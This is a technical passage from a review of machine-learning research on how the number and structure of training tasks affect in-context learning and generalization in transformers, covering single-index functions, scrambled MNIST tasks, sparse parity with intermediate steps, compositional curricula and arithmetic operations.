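Panwar and colleagues also report transience, which they call forgetting, for several function classes. They studied it closely only in linear regression, where it affected the networks with 128 to 2,048 tasks. These were also the networks whose predictions at the end of training fell between those of the retrieval formula and ridge regression. If the same happened with monomials, the transition could look more gradual in the finished networks than it was at each network's best point in training.

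### Pools of single-index functions

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* shows how memorizing can give way to generalizing without any switch between methods. A *single-index function* depends on its input only through one direction $a$:

$$y = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a \cdot x}{\sqrt{d}}\right) + \text{noise},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Each task has its own direction $a$, but the curve $\sigma$ is the same for all of them. The experiments used a parabola with an added slope,

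$$\sigma(t) = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,t + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{4}\,(t^2 - 1).$$

The study compared two simplified networks, each with a single layer of *linear attention*, which leaves out the exponential weighting of ordinary attention. The *feature learner* applies attention to the raw inputs and then passes the result through a learned curve $\hat\sigma$. With $L$ examples and a query $x_0$, its prediction is

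$$\hat{y} = \hat\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} y_\ell\; x_0^\top W x_\ell\right).$$

Inputs that point along $a$ tend to have larger outputs, because $\sigma$ increases on average. The average of $y_\ell x_\ell$ therefore points roughly along $a$. The learned matrix $W$ corrects this estimate, the network compares the corrected estimate with the query, and $\hat\sigma$ turns the result into a prediction.

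The *kernel learner* expands each input into a fixed list of linear and quadratic terms, then applies attention. The parabola is a linear function of these terms, so the network only has to solve a larger linear problem. For 24-dimensional inputs, the list has 323 entries, and the kernel learner's matrix has about 104,000 weights, compared with 576 for the feature learner.

Neither network can retrieve individual tasks in the way the regression and Markov chain networks do. For the feature learner, the theory shows what it stores instead. With unlimited training prompts and a simple linear readout while $W$ is being trained, the matrix becomes

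$$W = S\,(S + \tau I)^{-1}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{k=1}^{N_0} a_k a_k^\top,$$

where $N_0$ is the task count and $\tau$ is a constant that gets smaller as the training prompts get longer. $S$ describes how the training directions are spread out, but does not list them. $W$ keeps the parts of an estimate that lie in common directions and shrinks the parts in rare ones.

With two dimensions and one training task, $W$ keeps the direction of that task and deletes everything perpendicular to it. This removes noise on the training task, but it would also delete the signal from a new task in the perpendicular direction. As the number of tasks grows, $S$ approaches the identity matrix, and $W$ changes continuously from favoring the directions of the training tasks to treating all directions alike, so there is no reason to expect a jump.

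Experimental results were consistent with this. In 24 dimensions, the performance gap between training tasks and new tasks narrowed steadily for both networks as the pool grew from 24 to 48, 96, 144 and 192 tasks. Adding tasks improved the kernel learner on new tasks but made it worse on the training tasks. For the feature learner, the main effect was an improvement on new tasks.

The kernel learner can adapt more closely to a small pool because it works in a much larger space. In 24 dimensions, 24 random directions already span the feature learner's whole space, although unevenly. Even 192 tasks can't span the kernel learner's 323 dimensions. For long prompts and unlimited training, the predicted errors on training tasks are approximately

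$$\text{feature learner: } \frac{5}{3\alpha}\min\!\left(1, \frac{N_0}{d}\right), \qquad \text{kernel learner: } \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{N_0}{d}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{L}{d}.$$

The feature learner's error stops growing once there are as many tasks as dimensions, while the kernel learner's keeps growing. The two errors are equal at $N_0 = 5d/3$, which is 40 tasks in 24 dimensions. In the experiments, the kernel learner did better on the training tasks when there were 24 of them and worse when there were 48. This crossover only shows which network does better on the *training* tasks, so it isn't a task-count threshold.

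The study also varied the number of training prompts while keeping the pool at 24 tasks, this time in 32 dimensions. Always answering zero would again give an error of about 1. Each figure comes from a single training run.

| Network | Training prompts | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learner | 36,864 | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| Feature learner | 1,200,000 | 0.046 | 0.354 |
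| Kernel learner | 36,864 | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| Kernel learner | 1,200,000 | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With enough data, the kernel learner did better than the feature learner on training tasks but remained far worse on new ones. More prompts would barely help either network on new tasks. Even with unlimited data, the predicted errors are 0.36 for the feature learner and 0.67 for the kernel learner. This is probably because 24 directions leave at least eight of the 32 dimensions uncovered, and more examples of the same tasks can't cover them. The result is unusually clear evidence that the number of tasks matters separately from the amount of data.

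These predictions rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, though they closely matched the simulations in most conditions. The architecture is the larger limitation. A one-layer network without exponential weighting can't pick out a stored task, so we can't infer from its gradual change whether a full transformer would change gradually on the same functions.

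### Transformed image-classification tasks

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, report more distinct transitions. They built their tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they drew a random matrix $A$ and a random reordering $\rho$ of the ten labels, and turned every image $x$ with label $y$ into

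$$(Ax,\; \rho(y)).$$

The matrix scrambles the pixels in the same way for all images in a task, and the label reordering might change the label of every 3 to 7. The transformer received a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one.

Kirsch and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved from the first image in a sequence to the last. With few training tasks, the network did well on those tasks from the first image and did not improve with further examples. It could do this because a scrambled image can be enough to identify the matrix that produced it. In linear regression, an input doesn't identify the task, because inputs have the same distribution in every task.

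With more training tasks, accuracy rose over the sequence, but only for tasks seen in training, as in a retrieval solution. It took at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) training tasks for accuracy to rise on new tasks too.

They also tested the transformer on tasks built from an entirely different set of images, which is a stricter test than most task-count experiments use. After training on MNIST tasks and seeing 99 examples, the transformer correctly labelled 74% of MNIST images and 62% of images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where guessing would give 10%. A network trained by gradient descent on the same examples reached 70% and 51%. The transformer labelled only 19% of the colour photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly, so its method was general but not very powerful.

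The threshold also depended on network size, and only large transformers trained on many tasks could solve new ones. As a control, Kirsch and colleagues trained ordinary networks that saw a single image and no examples. The number of tasks these networks could fit grew in proportion to their size, and they never solved new tasks, as we would expect if they only memorized. By contrast, a large enough transformer could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks once it had learned to use the examples.

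The need for a large network contrasts with Park and colleagues' equal-computation results for Markov chains. Learning to classify scrambled images from examples is probably harder, and a small network may be unable to do it at all.

Kirsch and colleagues describe the changes as transitions between different algorithms, and the three kinds of behaviour are clearly different. But 8,192 is only the smallest number of tasks at which they saw general learning, and it would probably change with the images, the network and the length of training.

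### Mixing classes shortens the plateau

"Task diversity" can also refer to the number of function classes in the training data. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found that training on several classes at once helps a network learn each of them sooner. This result is about how quickly the network learns, not whether it switches away from memorizing.

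Garg and colleagues had seen plateaus like those in the Markov chain experiments. Their networks barely improved at learning 50-dimensional linear functions in 500,000 steps unless training began with easier, lower-dimensional problems.

Kim and colleagues trained transformers on one to six function classes with ten-dimensional inputs, and measured how many steps the networks took to leave the plateau. They kept the total number of prompts per step the same, so a network trained on six classes received a sixth as many prompts from each class as a network trained on one. The sparse parity functions in the table multiply two or three coordinates of the input, each of which is 1 or −1.

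| Function class | Steps when trained alone | Steps when trained with five others |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 35,600 | 1,900 |
| Sparse linear | 33,800 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic | 17,100 | 2,400 |
| Leaky ReLU (a bent linear function) | 9,700 | 1,900 |
| Sparse parity, two inputs | More than 1,000,000 | 2,300 |
| Sparse parity, three inputs | More than 1,000,000 | 3,200 |

For linear functions, the mixture reduced the number of steps needed to leave the plateau about 19-fold. Because only a sixth of the prompts were linear, the network needed about 110 times fewer linear prompts. Both figures are averages over three random seeds. The benefit also appeared in Mamba and Hyena, which are not transformers, and in mixtures where one class supplied half of the data.

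Regbench, a task with sequences produced by random automata (simple rule-based machines), was an exception to this effect. When Kim and colleagues added it, the other classes left their plateaus sooner, but Regbench did not.

During the plateau, the networks could already identify which class a prompt came from, but they made the same prediction for every function in that class. For example, if the weights of the linear functions average to $\mu$, the best such prediction is $\mu \cdot x$, and the networks' outputs closely matched it. They inferred the particular function from the examples only after the plateau. Kim and colleagues argue that the classes share some structure, and that training on a mixture helps the network learn it faster.

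This stage looks a little like retrieval, because the network recognizes a class and applies something it has stored about it. But Kim and colleagues drew new functions throughout training, so the network had no fixed pool of functions to memorize. A network trained on linear functions alone also learned to solve new ones, but took longer. Panwar and colleagues' monomial sets are function classes too, but they tested whether a network could handle *new* sets, whereas Kim and colleagues tested new functions from the same classes.

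Mixing classes could still affect a task-count threshold indirectly. If a mixture speeds up learning the general circuit more than it speeds up memorizing, the general rule could need fewer tasks to win the race that Gibson and colleagues described. Testing this would require training networks on each class alone and on the mixture, using a fixed pool of functions for each class and repeating the comparison at several pool sizes. Kim and colleagues did not use such pools.

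## Task families built from shared steps

A training set can hold a tiny share of a family's tasks and still contain every part of those tasks. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, studied families in which each task is a chain of $T$ steps, each with $D$ options. Such a family has $D^T$ tasks but only $D \times T$ different parts. They proved that training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to $D$ can be enough to solve the whole family. Their transformers behaved similarly, provided that both the examples and the answers showed the result of every step.

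For an input $x$, a task produces the results $y_1, \dots, y_T$ one after another:

$$y_t \sim P_{\theta_t}(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the option that the task uses at step $t$. Each result can depend on the input and on all earlier results.

With ten options at each of three steps, every task can be written as a three-digit number. Task 472 uses option 4 at the first step, option 7 at the second and option 2 at the third. The family has 1,000 tasks, but just ten of them (000, 111, 222, ..., 999) together cover every option at every step.

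### How many random tasks are enough

Randomly drawn tasks repeat some options before they reach others, so covering every option takes more than ten. A random task lacks a given option at a given step with probability $1 - 1/D$. After $n$ random tasks, the probability that at least one of the $DT$ parts is still missing is at most

$$DT\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{D}\right)^n < DT\,e^{-n/D},$$

which is 1% or less once $n \ge D \ln(100\,DT)$. For $D = 10$ and $T = 3$, this gives $10 \ln 3{,}000 \approx 80.1$, or 81 of the 1,000 tasks. With six steps, the family grows to a million tasks, but the formula asks for only 87.

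Fewer tasks already cover most of the family. On average, a share $(1 - 0.9^n)^3$ of the 1,000 tasks consists entirely of parts that occur in training:

| Random training tasks | Share of the family covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 40 | 96% |
| 81 | 99.9% |

If only coverage mattered, accuracy on held-out tasks would therefore rise gradually. The formula gives the number of tasks needed for nearly certain success, not a point where behaviour suddenly changes.

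The rest of the proof describes a learner that uses this coverage. It works out the steps of every training task and lists the options it has found for each step. Given examples of a new task, it picks the option from the first step's list that best fits them, then moves on to the second step. It needs at least $2\ln(100\,Tn)/c^2$ examples in the input, where $c$ measures how much the results of any two options differ. With that many, it identifies all the steps with a probability of at least 98%.

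The theorem assumes that the training tasks are sampled independently and uniformly from the whole family, and that the learner sees unlimited examples of each one. For each step, the learner must also start with a finite set of candidate rules that includes the true ones, and every wrong candidate must produce detectably different results. The main limitation is that the theorem covers a learner designed for the purpose and doesn't show that training would lead a transformer to the same method.

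This learner stores steps instead of whole tasks, so it fits neither the retrieval solution nor the inference solution. It can solve a held-out task made of familiar steps, but not one that contains a new step. Good scores on held-out tasks are therefore weaker evidence here that a network estimates the rule from the input alone.

### Sparse parity

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested the theory mainly on *sparse parity*. Each task has $k$ secret positions in a string of $d$ bits. The answer is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the input 10110 has three 1s there, so the answer is 1.

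The steps are *running parities*. The first is the bit at the first secret position, and each later one is the XOR of the previous parity and the bit at the next secret position. For the same input, the parities are 1, 0 and 1, and the last is the answer. There are $k$ steps, each with only $d$ possible positions, so $D = d$ and $T = k$.

Parity is hard to learn from final answers alone. Two different parity tasks agree on exactly half of all inputs, so applying a similar stored task is no better than guessing, as in modular arithmetic. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) reports that transformers never beat chance on strings of ten bits with two secret positions, a family of only 45 tasks. The gradients shrank almost to zero early in training. The examples contained enough information, because an ordinary feed-forward network trained on the same number of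 examples from one task learned it almost perfectly.

Abedsoltan and colleagues confirmed this failure. Without intermediate steps, their transformers did only slightly better than chance on held-out tasks, no matter how many of the 45 tasks they trained on. When every example included running parities, accuracy on held-out tasks became nearly perfect as the number of training tasks grew.

In the larger experiments, they used 15 bits and between three and seven secret positions. The transformers had three layers with one attention head each, and received 40 examples in the input. With 122 training tasks, accuracy on held-out tasks was above 95%, and the number of secret positions made little difference:

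| Secret positions | Possible tasks | Share used in training | Training tasks according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 455 | 27% | 127 |
| 5 | 3,003 | 4% | 134 |
| 7 | 6,435 | 2% | 139 |

The result for seven positions is the most impressive, because the network solved more than 6,000 tasks after training on 2% of the family. The training set held 20,000 examples, or only about 164 per task.

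They also varied the number of bits between 10, 15 and 20, with three secret positions, and found that the number of tasks needed grew roughly in proportion to $d \ln d$. This evidence is weaker because the corresponding number of training tasks at ten bits is 69 out of only 120, and three string lengths are too few to distinguish growth proportional to $d \ln d$ from growth proportional to $d$.

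To test whether the networks identified the steps, Abedsoltan and colleagues trained linear decoders to read each secret position from the last attention layer as the network produced the matching running parity. The decoders were right 91% to 100% of the time on tasks they had not been trained on. This supports the idea that the network first identifies which position a step uses and then applies the step, although a decoder can't show that the network uses the information the decoder reads.

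Two other families matched the theory less closely. In one, each task combined a row of bits through a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. With two options at each of 25 steps, the formula gives a requirement of only 18 training tasks. The networks trained on a few hundred, still a small fraction of the 33 million tasks in the family. In the other, each task translated a word through a chain of languages. The number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, whereas the theorem predicts logarithmic growth. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that this is because errors accumulate along the chain.

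### Why the intermediate steps matter

Without intermediate steps, a parity task is a single step with as many options as there are tasks. The theorem would then require training on practically the whole family, which is how Abedsoltan and colleagues explain the failure. But as the number of tasks rose, their networks also struggled on new inputs from the *training* tasks, where retrieval would have been enough. A lack of tasks is therefore only part of the problem. Training also fails to find any method that works, as in the stalled modular arithmetic runs.

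The running parities reveal more about the task, because the first one is a copy of the bit at the first secret position. They also give the network several targets to learn from instead of one, and the network can build on each result it has written down.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) partly separates these effects in a simpler setting, one fixed parity task with nothing to infer from examples. Networks trained to write out the steps were always right, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. Other networks wrote no steps but had the intermediate results as extra training targets, and they learned parity in 15 of 18 runs. So the extra targets can provide much of the benefit even when the network doesn't write out the steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why writing out the steps helps. Its upper bound on the error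 for parity grows exponentially with input length if the network answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out the steps. An upper bound can't prove that the one-pass network must fail, though.

The same contrast appears when markers in the input name the functions to apply. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained networks on chains of five functions, with five choices at each position. Networks that wrote out intermediate results needed between 30 and 100 training chains to handle nearly all 3,125 possible chains, while 2,000 were not enough for networks that gave only the final answer. Ramesh and colleagues point out that a network answering in one pass must apply the functions in successive layers, so it may need copies of the same function in several layers. A network that writes out its results can reuse the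 same layers for every step.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) found that when networks appear to combine functions without intermediate steps, most of their success comes from having trained on different chains that compute the same functions as the test chains. For example, sorting a word and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking the letter first and then sorting. Networks without intermediate steps got 70% right when every test chain had such an equivalent in training, but only 4% when none did.

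A chain that is missing from training is therefore not always a new task, and a held-out test that counts every missing chain as new can badly overstate what a network has learned. The parity results don't have this problem, because different sets of secret positions always give different functions.

### When the wrong tasks are missing

Abedsoltan and colleagues then chose the training tasks deliberately instead of at random. They used ten bits and three secret positions, so there are 120 tasks if each set of positions is listed in ascending order, as in their examples.

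| Tasks left out of training | Tasks left for training | Accuracy on the missing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All with position 5 as the second secret position | 100 | 45.6% |
| All that contain both positions 4 and 6 | 112 | 96.2% |

The first network did no better than chance, although it had trained on five-sixths of the family. The difference between 100 and 112 training tasks is too small to explain the gap in accuracy. The gap arises because the first training set lacks one option at one step, while the second contains every part used in the tasks left out of it. By the formula, 81 random tasks would be enough for ten options and three steps.

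This failure suggests that the network had learned a separate set of options for each step, much like the learner in the proof. Position 5 still occurred as the first or third secret position in 16 training tasks, so a network with a general procedure for testing any position at any step could have used it at the second step as well. He and colleagues did not run the corresponding test in modular arithmetic, where such gaps were less likely to matter because their rectangles of tasks repeated each coefficient.

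Ramesh and colleagues found similar limits. Networks trained on each function separately, but never on a chain, did not learn to chain functions together. Networks trained with certain functions always at certain places in the chain failed when the order changed, unless the training data included some chains in unusual orders. With a hundred such chains in the data, the networks succeeded only partly.

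Even an option that appears in training can lower accuracy if its frequency differs in testing. Pruthi and colleagues gradually changed how often each function appeared at each place in training compared with testing. The larger the mismatch, the lower the accuracy on new chains, even for networks that wrote out intermediate results. The task count alone doesn't measure this mismatch.

### Showing the simpler tasks in the input

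So far, the training set determined which steps a network could combine. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, kept the set of tasks fixed and changed the examples in the input. Each of their tasks was a nested exponential,

$$y = b^{\,a^x} \bmod 59,$$

with its own pair $(a, b)$. Its two sub-tasks are the single exponentials $a^x$ and $b^x$ modulo 59.

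For $a = 2$, $b = 6$ and $x = 3$, the inner exponential is 8, and $6^8$ is 4 modulo 59, so $y = 4$. However, a network can't always pass the answer from one sub-task to the other. The powers of 6 modulo 59 repeat every 58 steps, so the exponent has to be taken modulo 58. For $x = 6$, the inner value is 64, which is 5 modulo 59 but 6 modulo 58. The correct answer is $6^6$, or 46, while $6^5$ would give 47.

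Lee and colleagues chose $a$ and $b$ from the 28 numbers whose powers modulo 59 include every number from 1 to 58. They trained on 80% of the 784 possible pairs. Every value of $a$ and every value of $b$ appeared in training, so only the combinations were new in testing.

Every input contained 24 examples. One group of networks received examples of $a^x$, then of $b^x$, then of the nested task, for instance ten, ten and four of each in turn. A comparison group received 24 examples of the nested task. The comparison group also trained on single exponentials, but in separate sequences, so both groups practised the same kinds of problem with the same weight in training.

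Both groups became accurate on new pairs, but the networks that saw the sub-tasks made fewer errors. They could usually answer the first nested question before seeing any nested examples. The comparison networks needed several examples, and their errors levelled off at a higher number.

The two groups of networks also computed the answer differently. On the nested task, linear decoders could recover both $b$ and the inner exponential modulo 58 from networks that had been given the sub-tasks, most accurately a few layers before the output, but did much less well on the comparison networks. The sub-task examples show the inner exponential only modulo 59, so the networks given those examples had not merely copied an earlier answer. He et al. had no such internal evidence for addition.

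Lee and colleagues acknowledge that decoders give only correlational evidence, but another test supports the same conclusion. They showed the networks the sub-tasks of one pair and then nested examples from a different pair. Networks trained with four or eight nested examples per input failed completely and did not improve as they saw more nested examples, so they must have relied on the sub-tasks. Networks trained with four examples of each sub-task and 16 nested examples improved slightly, so they could also learn a little directly from the nested examples. These networks had first learned to solve the nested task from its own examples and began to use the sub-tasks only later in training.

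Showing the sub-tasks helped only if the networks could learn them from the examples. With 41 instead of 59, networks needed more than ten examples to solve a single exponential, and only the arrangement with 11 examples of each sub-task reduced errors. The main results come from only two random splits of the data.

### Kinds of arithmetic and transfer by fine-tuning

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, used much broader tasks, each a whole operation on integers, such as adding two numbers, finding a greatest common divisor or reversing digits. They trained four-layer transformers on sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 operations, where each larger set contained the smaller ones. They kept four other operations for testing.

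A marker in the input identified the operation, so the networks never had to infer it from examples. To test a new operation, Meng and colleagues therefore *fine-tuned* the networks, continuing their training on a few examples of it and letting all the weights change.

In-context learning succeeds on a new task only if the trained network already has a method for solving it from examples. Fine-tuning can create that ability during the test, so it instead measures how easily the existing weights adapt. A network that has only memorized its training tasks may adapt quickly to a similar task by memorizing that one too. Neither retrieval nor inference implies a clear result, which also depends on settings such as the size of each weight update. An untrained network is an essential comparison because it can also learn from the examples.

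The clearest result is for *predecessor*, which subtracts 1 from a number. After fine-tuning on 20 examples, the networks scored as follows, averaged over three runs:

| Training before fine-tuning | Accuracy on predecessor |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 operations | 0.3% |
| 8 operations | 72% |
| The same 8 without *successor* | 17% |
| 16 operations | 21% |
| 16 operations, trained twice as long | 36% |

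There is good evidence that the jump between four and eight operations depended more on one closely related task than on the number of tasks. Only the set of eight included successor, which adds 1, and removing it eliminated most of the gain. The seven remaining operations each received slightly more training than before, so a lack of practice can't easily explain the drop. However, the results varied considerably between runs.

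Doubling the set to 16 operations made transfer worse, even though it still contained successor and now also subtraction. Meng and colleagues kept the total training fixed, so each operation received half as much. Accuracy on addition, one of the training tasks, fell from 86% to 35%. Doubling the total training gave each operation as much as before but recovered only part of the lost transfer, so the larger mixture probably also hurt transfer in some other way.

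Other new operations hardly benefited. With 20 examples, the network trained on eight operations reached 8% on modular addition, 1% on least common multiples and 0% on sorting. Modular addition is ordinary addition followed by taking a remainder, and both steps are on the full list of 16 training operations. But no training task required the networks to apply one operation to the result of another. Ramesh and colleagues' networks also failed to chain functions after training on single ones.

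Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with properties of permutations (orderings of a list), such as the number of items that stay in place. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 17% to 34% as the training set grew from 1 to 16 properties. A network with no prior training also reached 34%, but with weight updates 30 times as large. The network trained on 16 properties led it by about 12 percentage points when both used the smaller updates, and by 3 when both used the larger ones.
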